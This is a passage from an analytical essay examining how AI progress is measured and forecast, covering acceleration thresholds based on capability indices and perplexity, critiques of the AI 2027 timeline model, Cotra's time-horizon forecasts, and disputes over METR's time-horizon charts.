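| OpenAI | One model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

They propose a pace of at least five times the trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers to match the extra progress that two of the companies' thresholds allow. Twice the normal pace for a year adds 12 months of progress, and five times the normal pace for three months also adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months.

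The two rules give different results after the first year. A company that kept up twice the normal pace for three years would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing the proposed threshold. The pace METR estimates for Anthropic, about twice the old one for a year, would not cross it either. If the normal pace is 14 ECI points a year, crossing the threshold would take a gain of 17.5 points in three months, almost the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The proposal makes sense as a minimum that every company could accept, but it would miss the gradual acceleration that Anthropic's threshold is supposed to detect early.

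To test Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues compared it with Opus 4.5, the most recent record-setting model that was at least three months older. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. They divided this by a baseline of 16.4 points a year, measured between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got a ratio of 2.66, well below 5. Using Opus 4.6 as the comparison instead gave 3.29. The two ratios would be 3.2 and 4.0 if the baseline were the 13.6 points a year from the Opus 4.7 card.

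Anterola and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues as evidence that the choice of benchmarks doesn't matter much, because Ho and colleagues found a fairly stable slope across a hundred random selections of benchmarks. That slope was an average over more than two years, whereas the threshold depends on the ratio between a few months of progress and an earlier baseline. Ho and colleagues did not report that a ratio was similarly stable. They also used 38 public benchmarks, while the Mythos Preview calculation uses AECI scores from mostly internal ones. The best available statement on how benchmark choice affects the ratio comes from Anthropic, which calls that choice the greatest uncertainty.

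If two scores three months apart each have a standard error of 2 points, the pace calculated from them has a standard error of about 11 points a year, or 0.7 on the ratio. Noise that large would rarely make ordinary progress look five times as fast as the trend, but it would make a threshold of twice the trend unworkable over three months. A lower threshold needs a longer window, which delays the warning.

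### Perplexity instead of benchmarks

An acceleration threshold could also rest on a measure that needs no benchmarks. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

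Perplexity avoids combining hundreds of benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the text. The result also depends on how a model divides that text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, e^(−500), but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their perplexities are e^2 ≈ 7.4 and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies would therefore have to measure per character or in some other common unit.

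Perplexity would also miss some gains in capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity might have missed much of the progress made by the reasoning models of late 2024, which arrived when the ECI accelerated most clearly.

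## Forecasts drawn from chosen trend lines

A forecast extends a trend line beyond the last model anyone has tested, so curves that fit today's data similarly well can give dates that are years apart. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The authors say they had mostly written the scenario before METR released its time-horizon chart in March 2025. They then used the chart to support their dates.

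### The curve behind AI 2027

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend until models can handle long enough tasks. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time starts at 15 minutes and at first doubles every 4.5 months. The two main forecasters disagreed about the length required, which Eli Lifland put at 10 years of work for a person and Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months.

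The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is then

time = T × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Here T is the length of the first doubling and r is 0.9. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T/(1 − r), or 45 months. The superexponential curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years.

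In the table, a month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000. The table leaves out the extra speed-up the forecasters added for AI's help with research.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. The higher threshold adds 28 months to the forecast on the exponential curve but only eight on the superexponential curve.

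The two curves are hard to tell apart in early data. After nine months, the exponential gives a horizon of 60 minutes and the superexponential gives 65. They don't differ by a factor of two until about month 19, and METR's 95% interval for a single model, o3, spanned a factor of 2.7.

### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the computational physicist titotal, showed how loosely the data constrained the forecast. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 models on METR's chart, both faster than exponential and with three parameters. The fits were almost identical, but one curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

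titotal also objected that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on T and r, not on how capable models are today. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that less capable models should have a longer doubling time, which would move the whole curve to the right. That is reasonable, but it leaves the forecast very sensitive to the doubling time T, since each extra month in T delays the date at which the horizon becomes infinite by ten months.

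Titotal also found a bug. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped it up by 3% to 30%. Fixing the bug moved the median date about nine months later, and the AI Futures Project paid titotal $500. With all the corrections from titotal and another critic, Lifland's median for this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

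The group kept the superexponential curve and said it should have given that curve more weight. It mainly argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. It also argues that long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Neither argument establishes when the bend begins. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. METR's tasks at the time couldn't test this, because the longest took about 30 hours. Fithian found that, apart from the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's difficulty for AI rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time people take to do it.

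### The graph shown to the public

Many people saw a graph on the AI 2027 website rather than the model itself. titotal found four problems with it:

- It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15.
- It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve badly.
- Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, while the model used 10%.
- The curve did not come from the model at all.

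Later versions fixed the first two problems. Lifland told titotal that the curve was meant only to give a rough sense of the forecast. After comparing it with actual simulations, he agreed that it was not representative. By then two co-authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had plotted new models on versions of the graph and presented the results as weak evidence for the forecast.

The graph also misled critics. GPT-5's 80% horizon in August 2025 was 25 minutes. The superexponential model's median settings, counted from April 2025, give about 28 minutes for early August and just over an hour for December, but the graph showed four hours for the end of the year. In the comment thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader cited the four-hour figure and called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the model.

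AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found time horizons on pace with a central run of the model, but behind the "erroneously graphed" curve. The exponential curve predicts nearly the same horizons for 2025, so the match with the central run isn't evidence that progress is superexponential.

### Other predictions for 2025

AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a co-author said this meant the end of August. The best score the AI Futures Project counted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The table adds two median forecasts from a survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these forecasts with the results. RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning research problems.

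| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey, RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

How accurate a forecast looks afterwards also depends on the benchmark and the starting score. The survey's forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified but almost exactly right about RE-Bench. For AI 2027's SWE-bench Verified forecast, the AI Futures Project counts from a score of 72%, which means models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. A commenter on tdo's thread put the record at AI 2027's release at about 64%, which would mean models made half of the predicted gain.

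### How the group's forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project's dates first moved later and then earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons were partly new models and partly changes in measurement. The group had switched to METR's revised tasks, which show a faster recent trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required task length from three years of human work to one, which at a four-month doubling time moves the forecast about six months earlier.

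By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, including strong disagreement about the shape of the curve (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

The largest recent change in forecasts followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers it would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

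Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which puts the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance. But if the total acceleration is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a multiplier of only about 1.2.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

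Ajeya Cotra also had to choose between a long trend and a faster recent one. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's release would have given about 46 hours, which is above her 80th percentile, so she gave the recent trend less than a one in five chance of continuing at that pace.

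On 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra judged the forecast much too low. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues measured METR's November figure of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, while Cotra's figure of 100 hours referred to the kind of task in METR's earlier set. Because the tasks changed, the November figure is weaker evidence than it appears that Cotra's first forecast succeeded and her second failed.

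Connecting Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate to the new 27-hour estimate would give a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's figure of 3.6 months. At METR's rate, a line of models starting from 12 hours in February would reach about 96 hours by the end of December. The two estimates are therefore probably on different scales, although the 12-hour estimate is uncertain enough for error to explain part of the gap. Results on the earlier tasks can't show whether the scales differ, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

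Early in 2026, by contrast, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November doubling time shows no slowdown so far.

### A one-month doubling time from one model

An online essay written soon after Claude Mythos Preview was announced shows how much a single new model can change a forecast. Its author chose 3 as the change in slope, a value near the middle of Anthropic's range (1.86 to about 4.3), and divided a doubling time of three months by it to get one month.

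The author then used the top of Anthropic's range to estimate that Mythos Preview's time horizon had doubled 2.86 times since Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to 87. The author's direct reading of Anthropic's chart suggested a smaller gain, equal to about six months of normal progress, which would have put the horizon at 48 hours. Starting from 87 hours, the author projected seven more monthly doublings, reaching 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work.

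The author called all the numbers extremely uncertain and did not consider the scenario likely. The author also warned against relying heavily on an extrapolation from so little data, concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, and noted that Opus 4.7 had returned to Anthropic's earlier trend. METR's November figure of 27 hours is about 400 times shorter than the projected horizon, a gap far too large for the new tasks to explain.

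### Witkin's case against the METR graph

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measurements on which these forecasts depend. His main objections are:

- The tasks are much tidier than real work. On the messier half, by METR's own rating, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.
- METR had only about three successful human attempts per task in its main set. The people came mostly through its staff's professional networks, and METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed and success.
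- On problems from METR's own code, its engineers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders whose times METR used for comparison.
- About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of the chart have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

A common reply is that errors in the hours don't affect the doubling time if every estimate is off by the same factor. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster, the true range of task lengths is narrower and progress is slower than METR reports.

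The logic is right, but the error could make progress look either faster or slower than it is. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 4 minutes to 4 hours with a doubling time of four months. If the long tasks really take specialists one hour, the doubling time becomes six months. If the times for the long tasks are correct but the short tasks really take one minute, it becomes three months. Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests that the short tasks have the larger error. METR found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

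Witkin also objects that METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis addresses this objection for random errors in the times, but not for every error that grows or shrinks with task length.

One reader of Witkin's article agreed that the hours were doubtful but thought the steady exponential pattern was the important result. Another asked critics for specific predictions, noting that some had expected no such trend outside software, whereas METR's later study of other fields suggested there was one. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that an author of the original paper has explained why he thinks its central findings hold up. METR's November tasks partly address the complaint about realism, and Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended ones.

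Witkin concludes that the graph's flaws cannot be fixed. His objections are a good reason not to read a five-hour horizon as five hours of a specialist's work, but they don't show that the rapid growth is an illusion.

### A chart of slow progress

Selection can also make progress look slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores. For matched models, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. When he instead uses the best model as of 1 September, the estimated horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure.

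A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so performance on real work could be 18 months behind the benchmark and still improve at the same rate. Naam's claim that it improves much more slowly rests on four months of OpenAI's data, from June to October, so the timing of one or two releases could decide the result. METR's horizon barely rose in the six months before GPT-4o, and then grew rapidly.

The chart also contains little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Naam acknowledges this, explains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. The missing data still seriously limit his conclusion about the whole field.

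### Judging a published trend chart

When an analyst leaves data off a trend chart, readers need to know whether the analyst would have made the same choice if the result had gone the other way. A stated reason helps if the analyst applies it consistently. The AI Futures Project left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off its graph, which made the curve fit better. It explained why only when titotal asked, saying that the models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. That might be a fair rule, but the group kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was just eight seconds.

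A rule fixed in advance gives stronger protection. AI 2027's prediction for SWE-bench Verified specified a benchmark, a score and a date, so anyone could see that it had missed. By contrast, the group adjusted the curve on its public graph when it added new models, so a good fit to those models did not test the forecast. A useful rule also has to specify the version of the test, because the test can change before the forecast period ends, as METR's tasks did in the case of Cotra's forecast.

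Showing alternatives lets readers see how much a choice matters. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models without trend lines, with public models only, and with Opus models only. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast likewise gives dates for the superhuman AI researcher from several methods, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

A sensitivity test should include alternative assumptions that could overturn the result. AI 2027's second forecasting method assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at 2.0, and AI 2027 reported that using limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that the method was forecasting when models would score 1.5, which is below every limit tested. With a limit of 1.4, models would never have reached that score.
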